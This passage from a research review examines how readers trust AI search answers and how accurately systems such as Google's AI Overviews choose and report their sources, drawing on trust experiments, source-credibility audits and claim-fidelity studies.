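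Without Overviews, some of the people who now don't click would have opened a page, taken its first plausible statement without checking it and left, much as most of the students did in the lateral reading studies. But they would at least have seen the site's name and design and had a chance to notice that something was wrong.

Whether a source is worth checking depends on how often answers are wrong, how often a check would reveal the error, and how much harm the error would do. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and opening a source exposes half of the errors. A reader then has to check 40 answers, on average, to catch one mistake. If each check takes a minute, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would be worse than losing 40 minutes. A wrong answer about an actor's age would rarely be that bad, but one about a child's head injury could be far worse.

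Pew's 1% is an average over both kinds of question. A rate that low would be alarming for medical advice, but reasonable if most of the searches were for simple facts such as an actor's age. To tell misplaced trust from a sensible shortcut, researchers would have to record what each answer said, whether it was right and what the reader did as a result. Neither Pew's browsing records nor the field experiment includes all three.

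## What makes readers believe an AI answer?

Clicks don't show what readers believe, so researchers have also asked people to rate answers, use them to make decisions, or give their opinion on an issue after reading one. These measures sometimes give different results, because a person can give an answer a middling rating and still act on it.

### The same text with and without an AI label

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments, in which 4,927 American adults each read answers to nine queries in March and April 2024. Five queries were about policy debates, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime, and four were more general, such as how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI search, and every group read the same words.

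Participants were randomly assigned to one of six groups. One group read plain text and knew that AI had written it. A second saw the text in the layout of a featured snippet, with a notice that AI had not written it. The other four groups each saw the AI text with a different addition: clickable references, coloured highlighting, feedback from other users, or an explanation of how the system works.

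People rated how much they agreed, on a 7-point scale, that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral measured trust by averaging the five ratings, with the bias score reversed. They also asked whether people would share the answer with an interested friend. The table gives the difference from plain AI text, in points.

| Group | Trust | Willingness to share |
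|---|---|---|
| Traditional search label and layout | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI text with references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI text with highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI text with user feedback | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI text with an explanation | −0.01 | +0.01 |

People trusted the text slightly less when they thought AI had written it, but this difference may be due to chance. The main analysis treated the 44,343 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine, and someone who rates one answer generously will probably rate the others generously too. Li and Aral tested whether this mattered by reshuffling the group assignments 500 times and counting how often chance alone produced a difference as large. For trust it did so 27% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant. For willingness to share it did so 2.4% of the time. The effects of references and highlighting also passed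 this test.

The "traditional search" group saw a single block of text without references or a list of results. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the label and layout, not of losing the cues on a results page. About a third of participants had never used a search engine that writes answers, so opinions may have changed since. Trust in the AI text was higher among frequent users of such tools, people with a college degree and people who worked in technology.

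### References that nobody opens

References raised trust by 0.09 points, less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings. This small effect did not depend on whether the references were sound. For seven of the queries, Li and Aral showed each person in the reference group four answers with valid references and three with one reference replaced by a broken or irrelevant link. People trusted the answers with a bad link 0.02 points less, which was not a significant difference.

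The researchers left the other two queries out of this comparison because Google's own answers already had faulty references. The answer on how governments fight inflation recommended more spending and lower taxes, and it cited an article about fighting deflation.

Readers have to open a link to find out that it is broken. On each page, people in the reference group spent about six seconds longer and made 0.33 more clicks than those who saw plain AI text, which suggests that they opened links on only a minority of pages. Even someone who opened one link could have missed the broken one.

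In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The chatbot replied in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that participants could hover over to see a web address. Some participants got valid citations, which were pages Google returned in a search for the answer's text. Others got random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

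On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their trust in answers without citations at 7.73 on average, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. People checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and checking meant only hovering over the citation number to see the address. People shown five citations were more likely to check at least once (58%) than people shown one (25%).

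After adjusting for participants' age, politics and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues found that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. With random citations, trust was 0.27 points lower than with valid ones and about 0.13 points higher than with none. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when citations were random, but a 0.13-point difference is small enough to be due to chance.

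Li and Aral found that bad references made almost no difference, while Ding and colleagues found a clear effect. The experiments' designs could explain the different results. In Li and Aral's experiment, only one reference in an answer was bad, and the researchers had chosen the topics. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, every random citation was irrelevant and people had asked the questions themselves, so a web address about something else might have stood out.

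However, too few people checked the citations for this to explain much of the gap. A random citation looks like a valid one until someone hovers over it. Answers whose random citations people checked averaged 7.55, roughly 0.7 points below answers with valid citations. If people checked one answer in ten, a drop of that size would lower the overall average by only 0.07 points, about a quarter of the gap. Lingering suspicion doesn't explain the rest either, because people who had seen a random address did not trust later answers less. Some of the gap probably arose because the two groups contained different people asking different questions. The safer conclusion is that most readers respond to the presence of a citation and never learn whether it is any good. They can therefore be misled when an AI answer cites pages that don't support it, which sometimes happens.

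### Highlighting and feedback

Highlighting is meant to show readers which parts of an answer to doubt. Li and Aral added it by hand, using green for statements with valid references and orange for claims that conflicted with other evidence online. Some answers had both colours and some had only orange. Li and Aral conclude in their abstract that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low.

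The evidence on how high-confidence (green) highlighting affects trust is weak because nobody saw answers with only green highlighting. People trusted answers with only orange highlighting 0.34 points less than answers with both colours. If they saw about equal numbers of the two kinds, the average effect of −0.16 points implies that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and that both colours together barely changed it. Green may therefore have offset the effect of orange. Orange marked claims with real evidence against them, so a careful reader should have trusted those answers less.

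The feedback group saw a line stating what percentage of users had found AI information on the topic helpful. The percentage was random, between 65 and 95 for some answers and between 5 and 35 for others. People trusted answers with a low number 0.21 points less than answers with a high one, a difference more than twice the effect of references. Feedback had no effect on average because the high and low numbers cancelled out. Web users had long relied on the endorsement of others, and here endorsement affected trust even though the percentages were unrelated to the quality of the answers.

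The explanation, adapted from Google's, described the system's strengths and weaknesses. It didn't change trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

### Acting on a wrong answer

AI answers may be good enough to justify high ratings, so high ratings do not show that people trust them too much. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) measured overreliance, which is people's acceptance of wrong answers. Participants chose delivery vehicles by comparing two SUVs at a time and picking the one with more cargo space for its length, so every task had a correct answer.

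In the first experiment, 90 people did five such tasks with either a traditional search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The tool answered from its training and cited no sources. The last task included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner because the model tended to give its cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down.

| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 min | 1.6 min |
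| Average queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four easy tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the 4Runner task | 93% | 47% |

When the AI tool's answers were right, people using it took half as long and were no less accurate. On the 4Runner task, all 51 people using the tool chose as its answers indicated. The 24 who received correct information chose correctly, and the 27 who received wrong information chose wrongly. None of those 27 asked again about either vehicle. Because people were just as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, their acceptance was no evidence that an answer was correct (a likelihood ratio of 1).

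How people phrased the query mattered more than how well they judged the reply. Among people who made a single query, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, while those who got a right answer tended to have reworded it. All 11 people who made four or more queries received correct figures. Afterwards, users of the AI tool and users of the search engine rated their results equally reliable, but the AI users enjoyed the experience much more (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1).

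In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool for three tasks, with the difficult one last. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it generates. The researchers coloured measurements red if this probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. On the difficult task, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, compared with 58% with red and green and 53% with red alone.

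The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. On the difficult task, 31 people with highlighting first asked the tool to compare the vehicles directly, and 15 of them followed up with a useful query. On the previous task, where the answers were mostly right, 5 of 24 did so. Without highlighting, only 2 of 19 people followed up on either task. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people with highlighting also took longer over the difficult task, while people without it did not.

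The red warnings were unusually reliable, usually marking real problems, because Spatharioti and colleagues supplied the model with correct measurements for everything except the first query on the difficult task. If a system often marked correct figures in red, it would waste people's time, and they might learn to ignore the colour. Participants received the same payment however well they chose, so someone spending their own money on a car might have checked more. The 47% figure depends on a question the researchers picked because an old model got it wrong, so it doesn't estimate how often AI search misleads people today.

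Highlighting lowered trust in one study and improved decisions in the other. Both results would follow if highlighting led people to doubt questionable figures. However, the SUV buyers could query the tool again, while the people who saw highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment had no references to open and no search box. They spent five seconds less on each page than those who saw plain AI text.

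### One-sided questions and one-sided answers

Many searches concern matters of opinion, where an answer can leave the reader with a one-sided view even if every sentence in it is accurate. This problem is older than AI answers. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) cites earlier research in which biased lists of results and featured snippets shifted people's attitudes.

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, studied how people's own questions contribute to their belief in AI answers. In the first experiment, 115 people researched a controversial topic, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. Each person used ordinary web search, a chatbot, or a chatbot that gave references. For each topic, all three systems used the same balanced set of documents, with 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

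People asked more one-sided questions of the chatbots than of the search engine. For example, someone in favour of cancelling student debt might ask a chatbot why it would help the economy, but type just "student debt cancellation" into a search engine. A balanced collection does little to help when a question asks for only one side of it. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made the questions even more one-sided. These were early systems that the researchers built themselves, and today's chatbots may more often present the other side without being asked.

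Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested the effect of a one-sided answer on 2,004 American adults. Each person looked at a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the results on the page, so they contained nothing the control group could not read there.

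Summaries of benefits raised people's opinion of the product or practice by 0.38 points on a 6-point scale, and summaries of harms lowered it by 0.40. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, someone who read about the benefits would have a more favourable opinion than someone in the control group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

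Xu, Dash and colleagues also report that the summaries affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, though when each type of summary was considered separately, only summaries of harms had a significant effect. A summary at the top of the page changed opinions more than one in the middle, but its position made no significant difference to intentions or policy support.

The experiment removed some of readers' normal defences. The links did not work and the web addresses were invented, so nobody could give more weight to a health agency than to a raw-milk campaign. People also answered right after reading, and the shift may have faded within days. On the other hand, the 100-word summary shifted their answers even though the eight results shown with it were neutral or contradicted it.

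*AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. It also found that biased search information strongly affected attitudes, while a sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about this voting system were less affected. Similarly, the summaries of benefits in the health experiment had more influence on people less familiar with the topic.

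The two experiments had conflicting results on who is most at risk. In the health experiment, people who trusted AI more were more easily persuaded on several measures. In the voting experiment, people with more prior trust in AI were less easily persuaded by biased information. One reason may be that Xu, Dash and colleagues asked about trust after people had read the summary, when those it had convinced may have felt more trusting. Trust in AI is also a broad idea. Even in the voting experiment, people with stronger "machine heuristic" beliefs (roughly, that machines are more accurate and objective than people) were more easily persuaded.

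### Too much trust or poor cues

These results could mean that readers trust AI answers too much. The best evidence is the 27 people who accepted wrong information about the 4Runner, because the researchers knew the information was wrong and another query could have corrected it. The shifts in opinion on health topics also support this view. So do the low rates of checking in the citation experiment and in Pew Research Center's browsing records, though most of the unchecked answers may have been right.

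Another possibility is that readers are wary of AI but judge its answers by poor cues. An AI label did not make people trust a text more, and it made them less willing to share it. Yet they responded to links that did not work and to random approval ratings. Some users also describe themselves as cautious. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. Of these people, 31% said such errors had greatly reduced their trust, 20% said slightly and 49% said not at all. About one in nine said they trusted the answers less when more was at stake.

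Participants may overstate their caution, as people did in older studies of websites, and the researchers recruited some of them through their university and LinkedIn. Some lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of an error. The survey suggests why caution often fails. Of the people who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by their poor content. This works when an answer is absurd or contradicts itself, but a wrong cargo figure for a Toyota looks just like a right one. Discounting every AI answer by the same amount doesn't help readers tell which ones are wrong.

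The best test of the two explanations is how people respond to a good cue. If they trusted AI blindly, they would ignore a warning. In the second SUV experiment, highlighting roughly doubled the share who chose correctly, which favours the view that readers are willing to doubt an answer but usually can't tell when they should. Yet about half of the people who had asked for a direct comparison did not follow up usefully, and more than 40% of those with highlighting still chose the wrong vehicle. Poor cues seem to be the larger problem, but some people accept a doubtful answer even when it is marked in red.

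## Which sources do AI answers use, and do they report them accurately?

Few readers open the pages an AI answer cites, and most cannot reliably tell when the answer is wrong. They depend on the system to choose good pages and report their contents accurately. In audits, researchers test both by sending a system many queries, recording its answers and links, and comparing the answers with the cited pages.

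### Two audits with opposite results

Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sites and significantly fewer high-credibility sites than the ordinary results did. Xu and colleagues found the opposite in 7,583 Overviews, which they collected by running 55,393 trending queries in spring 2026. The sites cited in the Overviews had an average credibility of 0.732 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for all the sites linked on the same results pages.

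The two groups used different credibility ratings, which give a score or class to a whole web domain. Aral and colleagues took theirs from Media Bias/Fact Check, which classes news and information sites as high, medium or low. They merged the medium and low classes into one "low credibility" group. Xu and colleagues used PC1, a continuous score that combines several sets of expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000 on it, *The New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

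Whether a results page or an Overview appears to have better sources can depend on whether a study averages the sources' scores or sorts them into two classes, high and low. Suppose a results page has four links that score 0.75 and one that scores 0.10, and an Overview cites three sites that score 0.80 and two that score 0.65. The Overview has the higher average, 0.74 against 0.62. But if scores below 0.70 count as low, 40% of the Overview's sources are low, compared with 20% of the page's.

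The merged group also sounds worse than it is, because few of its sources are rated low. Grossman and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings in December 2025 to study searches about American politicians. Sites rated medium or low made up 11.4% of the Overviews' sources and 10.6% of those in ordinary search, while sites rated low made up 0.5% and 0.2%, respectively.

However, the choice of scale can't be the whole explanation. When Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting, which have more than two levels, the Overviews still scored 0.106 higher than the full page.

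The queries differed too. Almost nine in ten of Aral and colleagues' queries came from three collections released by Google, Microsoft and the question site Quora, and many were general-knowledge questions. Of the trending queries, 51% were about sport and 15% about entertainment. A results page about last night's match probably has more video clips and fan posts than one about the causes of typhoid, and these lower the page's average.

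### Why rank matters

Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, about 32 per query. Aral and colleagues collected ordinary results through a commercial service, which returned about nine in the audit by Grossman and colleagues. A reader who opens one of the top results doesn't see most of the 32 links, so Xu and colleagues also compared each Overview with only the first few.

| Links from the results page | Overview's sources | Results page | Difference |
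|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

The Overview's average changes slightly from row to row because some queries had no rated site among the first few links. Every query counts equally in these rows, so the last row also differs a little from the overall averages of 0.732 and 0.611.

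The Overviews' large advantage comes from links far down the page, which few people click. Xu and colleagues tried two ways of giving higher links more weight. When each position counted half as much as the one above it, the ordinary results scored 0.016 higher than the Overviews. When each counted 80% as much, the Overviews scored 0.021 higher. The top link gets 50% of the weight in the first scheme and 20% in the second. In the 2014 figures it received 31% of clicks, which is between the two, so for someone who clicks as people did then, the Overview's sources and the ordinary results would be about equally credible. Both differences are far smaller than the gap between Reuters and *The New York Times*.

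The Overviews' advantage over the full page also seems to come mostly from citing less social media, rather than from citing better news sites. Xu and colleagues made further comparisons using only sites rated on both PC1 and another scale. In two of these, the average PC1 score rose to about 0.8, probably because most of the big social platforms were excluded, and the Overviews' lead on PC1 shrank to less than 0.01.

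Neither group ran the other's queries, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the queries, the ratings or the number of links. Google may also have changed which sources it used between the two audits.

Both audits also leave out many sites. Media Bias/Fact Check had ratings for only 18.7% of the domains in the Overviews that Aral and colleagues collected and 20.8% of those in the ordinary results. Their finding that Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sites and more centrist and right-leaning ones is based only on these rated domains, about a fifth of the total. PC1 covered 60.4% of the links in the Overviews and 48.6% of those in the ordinary results. It has no score for nfl.com, the official site of American football's main league, although the site is one of the best sources for game dates. Scoring whole domains also means that a health agency's Facebook post gets the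 same credibility score as a hoax on Facebook.

### What the Overviews cite

In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 29.8% of the domains cited in an Overview were not on the first page of results, and 52% were not in the top ten. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) found from 4,706 queries in September 2025 that, on average, 53% of the domains in Overviews were outside the top ten results and 27% were outside the top 100.

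These less visible sources scored no worse on PC1, averaging 0.757 compared with 0.724 for cited sites that did appear on the page. But a reader who scrolls down to compare the Overview with the ordinary results may find few of the pages it cites.

Xu and colleagues defined user-generated content as pages on 11 platforms without strong editorial moderation, such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. These pages made up 14.2% of the Overviews' citations but 49.9% of the links on the results pages. YouTube was the most cited site, with 5.5% of citations, ahead of Wikipedia with 4.4%. The share of user-generated content was 10.7% for health and 28.9% for beauty and fashion, where people often want to see a product in use.

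Huang and colleagues found a smaller difference, probably because they counted only the main list of results and used older, more factual queries. Social media and forums made up 8.5% of the Overviews' citations and 13.4% of the ordinary results.

At least 50.6% of the pages cited in the Overviews carried display advertising. The true share is higher, because Xu and colleagues counted social media pages as having no ads without checking them. The rate was 60% for sport and 28% for health. Readers who don't open the pages can't use the ads to help judge the source.

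The audits also disagree about whether AI answers favour well-known sites. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites than ordinary results did. Grossman and colleagues found the reverse, especially for the first source listed, which came from a top-1,000 site for 40.0% of queries in Overviews and 52.7% in ordinary search. They also found that Overviews were significantly less likely to cite government and educational sites. Kirsten and colleagues likewise found a smaller share of top-1,000 domains in Overviews (34%) than in ordinary results (38%). The groups used different queries, and Aral and colleagues used a different popularity list from Grossman and colleagues.

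### Citation precision and recall

A good source is useful only if the answer reports it correctly. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that the pages cited beside them fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Suppose an answer makes four claims and has five citations:

| Claim | Pages cited beside it | Pages among these that support it |
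|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | C | C |
| 3 | D, E | None |
| 4 | None | None |

Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations support the claims they are attached to, so precision is 60%. A system could raise its recall by indiscriminately adding many links to every sentence, but its precision would fall, and a reader who opened a link at random would be less likely to find support for the claim.

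In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines. Huang and colleagues report that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (citation recall). Grossman and colleagues report that a quarter of the citations did not support their sentence, so about 75% did (citation precision). All four systems have changed a great deal since then.

Xu and colleagues used a more lenient test, comparing each claim with all the pages cited anywhere in the Overview. In this example, if page A supported claim 4, which has no link beside it, that claim would pass, and claim fidelity would be 75% even though recall is 50%.

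### How often the pages support the claims

Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| The pages conflict with each other about it | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
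| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported, because the cited pages either conflict with them or don't back them up. According to one Overview, the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but according to a cited page it would only loop around it. According to another, the ticket site AXS sold tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. A claim that is missing from the cited pages may still be true, because the model could have learned it in training or taken it from another source, so the 11.0% is not the share of claims that are false.

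Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too favorable to the Overview. The model that extracted the claims missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of Overviews, so the audit did not check those.

Unsupported claims were concentrated in some Overviews. An Overview contained about 13 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, perhaps a quarter of Overviews would have no unsupported claims, but 41.9% had none. In 2.7% of Overviews, fewer than half the claims had support. Fully supported and poorly supported Overviews look the same to readers.

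Xu and colleagues could not read social media and video pages, which may have supported some claims. If those pages supported every failed claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%, which the researchers treat as a lower bound. This assumption is generous because it treats claims as supported even when another cited page contradicts them, and a supporting video would not remove the contradiction. Reclassifying only those failed claims that no readable page mentioned gives a rate of about 6.7%.

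Weather queries slightly inflated the failure rate. Google fills in temperatures from live data, and the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, only 48% of claims passed. But this category contained under 2% of the Overviews, so it probably added less than one percentage point to the overall failure rate.

### A respected name beside a claim

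Xu and colleagues conclude that source quality and claim fidelity are largely independent, though they give no correlation. In their results by subject, the two seem somewhat related. The five subjects with the highest fidelity were health, politics, science, business and hobbies, and all had above-average source scores. Shopping was below average on both measures, as was jobs and education. But the researchers suggest that Google may apply stricter checks to subjects such as health. Such checks would raise fidelity whichever pages the system used.

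If a domain's reputation is independent of whether the cited page supports the claim, a respected domain is equally likely to appear beside supported and unsupported claims. Seeing one therefore doesn't change the odds that the claim is supported (a likelihood ratio of 1). Readers can still learn something about the page from the domain name, but they also need to know whether the claim is on it.

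Suppose a respected site is right 95% of the time, it supports 89% of the claims an AI system attributes to it, and half of the unsupported claims happen to be true. About 4.5% of the claims will then be wrong because the site was wrong (0.89 × 0.05), and 5.5% because the system attributed a false claim to the site (0.11 × 0.5). More than half of the errors therefore come from the system's reporting, and readers can't detect them from the site's reputation. The share of errors that comes from reporting grows as the site's accuracy improves.

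An AI answer can mislead readers who trust it because it refers to a real study. Aral and colleagues cite a case from a 2024 report by University of Washington researchers, in which Google's AI search stated that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study it referred to had found the higher risk in women who decided against an abortion.

### Medicine and baby care

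The highest reported rates of unsupported medical claims come from chatbots. Kevin Wu and colleagues tested several language models in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025). According to the summary by Aral and colleagues, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. Even with one of the best systems, about 30% of individual claims lacked support, and nearly half the responses were not fully supported. Clinicians validated the results.

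In the audit by Xu and colleagues, only 5.2% of claims in health Overviews lacked support. Google's system may follow its sources more closely than the chatbots did, and models improved between the two studies. But the figure comes from 74 Overviews on trending health topics, and the audit counted a claim as supported if any cited page backed it. The newer and much larger set of health Overviews that Agnoli and colleagues collected is less reassuring. Those answers earned only about 40% of the points for accuracy and completeness. An answer can match its sources and still leave out most of what a doctor would want the patient to know.

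The percentages also depend on whether researchers count claims or whole answers. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims lacked support, but 58.1% of Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

In the latest audit of baby care and pregnancy queries (Hu and colleagues, 2026), AI Overviews and featured snippets disagreed on 33% of queries. If these were all real contradictions, at least one of the two was wrong each time, so at least about one in six of their answers was wrong. The audit also found that both rarely included medical safeguards, which matter most to a parent deciding whether a symptom can wait.

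### News

Journalists have tested how AI assistants handle news in two large studies. The BBC published the first in February 2025 and found significant issues in more than half of the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the second with the BBC. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Their journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common news questions, such as whether Donald Trump can run for a third term. They then reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025).

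*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* says that 45% of the answers tested had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%.

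DW describes the change from the first round as a minor improvement, but the second round covered many more countries and languages, so comparing the two figures does not reliably measure progress. The judges worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants use, and they may have been stricter about sourcing than an ordinary reader. They also graded only AI answers, so the audit cannot show whether someone who skimmed a few search results would have been better informed.

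The October 2025 figures are now more than a year old and describe assistants that the companies have since replaced. At the time, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the same results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

AI answers can also name the wrong publisher. Aral and colleagues cite two tests by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. In 2024, ChatGPT Search gave confident but wrong answers in 146 of 200 attempts to identify a quotation's source. In 2025, AI search engines cited the wrong news source 60% of the time. These errors are especially harmful to careful readers, who may look up the named publisher, find it trustworthy, and wrongly believe it published the text.

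### Accurate reports of bad pages

An answer can also accurately report a page that is wrong. In December 2025, a few hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won. The AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained that result. This claim could pass a fidelity test that requires support from only one cited page.

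The wording of a query can lead a system to such pages, much as copied headlines did in the search experiments by Aslett and colleagues. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026), by Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam, examines this for two theories. One holds that the trails behind aircraft, which believers call "chemtrails", are part of a secret programme to change the weather. The other holds that "15-minute cities", a planning idea for neighbourhoods with everything close by, are a plot to control residents. For a week in January 2026, the researchers ran both neutral queries and ones that a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation".

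Most Overviews for believers' queries rejected the theories, though often with little more than a statement that they were misinformation. Overviews rarely mentioned the older chemtrails theory. For 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the Overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One described the "control aspect" as critics' focus and as a blurring of convenience and surveillance.

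Kasianenko and colleagues quote a Google spokesperson, who told the news site The Conversation that the vast majority of Overviews are accurate and that, like ordinary search, they aim to match web content to the words of the query. The ordinary results had the same weakness, since believers' queries also returned YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories. Those results showed the names of the people and platforms behind them, but the Overview presented the same ideas in Google's own neutral prose.

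### Pages written by AI

Some of the cited pages were themselves written by a language model. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI search services 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, classified about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages they tested as AI-generated.

| Service | Share of cited pages classed as AI-generated |
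|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share of AI-written pages is probably higher. In a test, Pangram correctly classed all 200 human-written texts but missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. If it misses AI-written cited pages at the same rate, the true share would be about 23%. However, the researchers only assumed that AI had written all 105 articles. They also could not read 27% of the cited links, including links to PDFs and deleted pages.

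These AI-generated pages are hard to avoid by remembering a few bad sites, because the 25 most cited domains accounted for only 2.9% of them. The rest were spread across more than 1,700 other sites.

AI-written pages can be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test whether the ones they found were. They also did not run the questions through an ordinary search engine, so we cannot tell from their audit whether AI search cites such pages more often than a results page links to them. The clearer danger is that two pages written by the same model may repeat the same mistake, and an AI answer that cites both will seem to have independent support for it.

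### Different systems, different sources

The sources a reader gets depend heavily on the system. Huang and colleagues compared Overviews with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using web search. The OpenAI model took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopaedias and other reference works and 0.1% from social media and forums. Overviews took about 10% from reference works. Only about a quarter of the 100 domains that each system cited most appeared on both lists.

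Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Google Search and Overviews both used regularly but Gemini never cited. All 21 had opted out of letting Gemini use their pages. Someone who asks Gemini about the news may therefore get an answer that omits the outlets they would have looked for first, with no explanation.

Systems also differ in how much they search. In tests by Kirsten and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search usually cited no pages. Without searching, it correctly answered all 249 questions about the capitals of countries and territories, but it reported that the boxer Ricky Hatton was alive shortly after he had died. Overviews cited nearly six pages per question about capitals and made one mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia.

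AI answers can draw much less on some of their cited sources than on others. Huang and colleagues estimated how much of each Overview's content its cited pages could account for. Social media and forum pages accounted for 22 percentage points less than the average source in the same answer, while Wikipedia accounted for 5 points more. Part of this gap may come from the method, which favours long pages because they have more passages that could match a claim. A reader who sees Reddit among the links may think the answer includes ordinary people's experiences when it contains little of them.

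Even an AI search system restricted to one website has to choose whose words to use. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked Reddit Answers, the forum site's own AI search, 10,000 questions three times each. Reddit Answers strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was more likely to use formal, directive comments than personal stories, and when it did use stories, its rewriting removed much of the first-person language. Someone who wants to know what living with a diagnosis is like therefore misses the personal experience they were looking for, even if every sentence has a source.

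The sources also change when someone asks the same question again. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months and found that only 18% of the pages in Overviews were the same, compared with 45% in ordinary search. When Grossman and colleagues made small edits to the wording, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", the overlap between the two lists of sources was 0.49 for Overviews and 0.74 for ordinary results, where 1 means identical. Kirsten and colleagues also asked questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither", and up to 27% of the answers changed within five minutes. A reader who checks an answer and finds it sound therefore learns little about the answer the next person will get.

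## How do the models decide which sources to believe?

An AI search system judges a page when the search engine retrieves and ranks pages, when the model weighs retrieved pages that disagree, and when the system selects pages to link to. These three judgements can differ. For instance, the model might take a fact from a forum post while the system links to a newspaper that reports the same fact.

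### Google's account of the three stages

In November 2026, Google explained to website owners how its AI search features use and cite sources, in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. Schwartz (2026) quotes the main steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. For an AI Overview, Google's systems first check that the ranked results are relevant to the query, then give the model snippets from them. The model may also run related searches on parts of the query. It writes the response from what it finds, then cites pages that support the response, which Google calls corroboration. The systems choose which links to display by balancing relevance and quality signals from the ranking with a clear layout and diverse sources.

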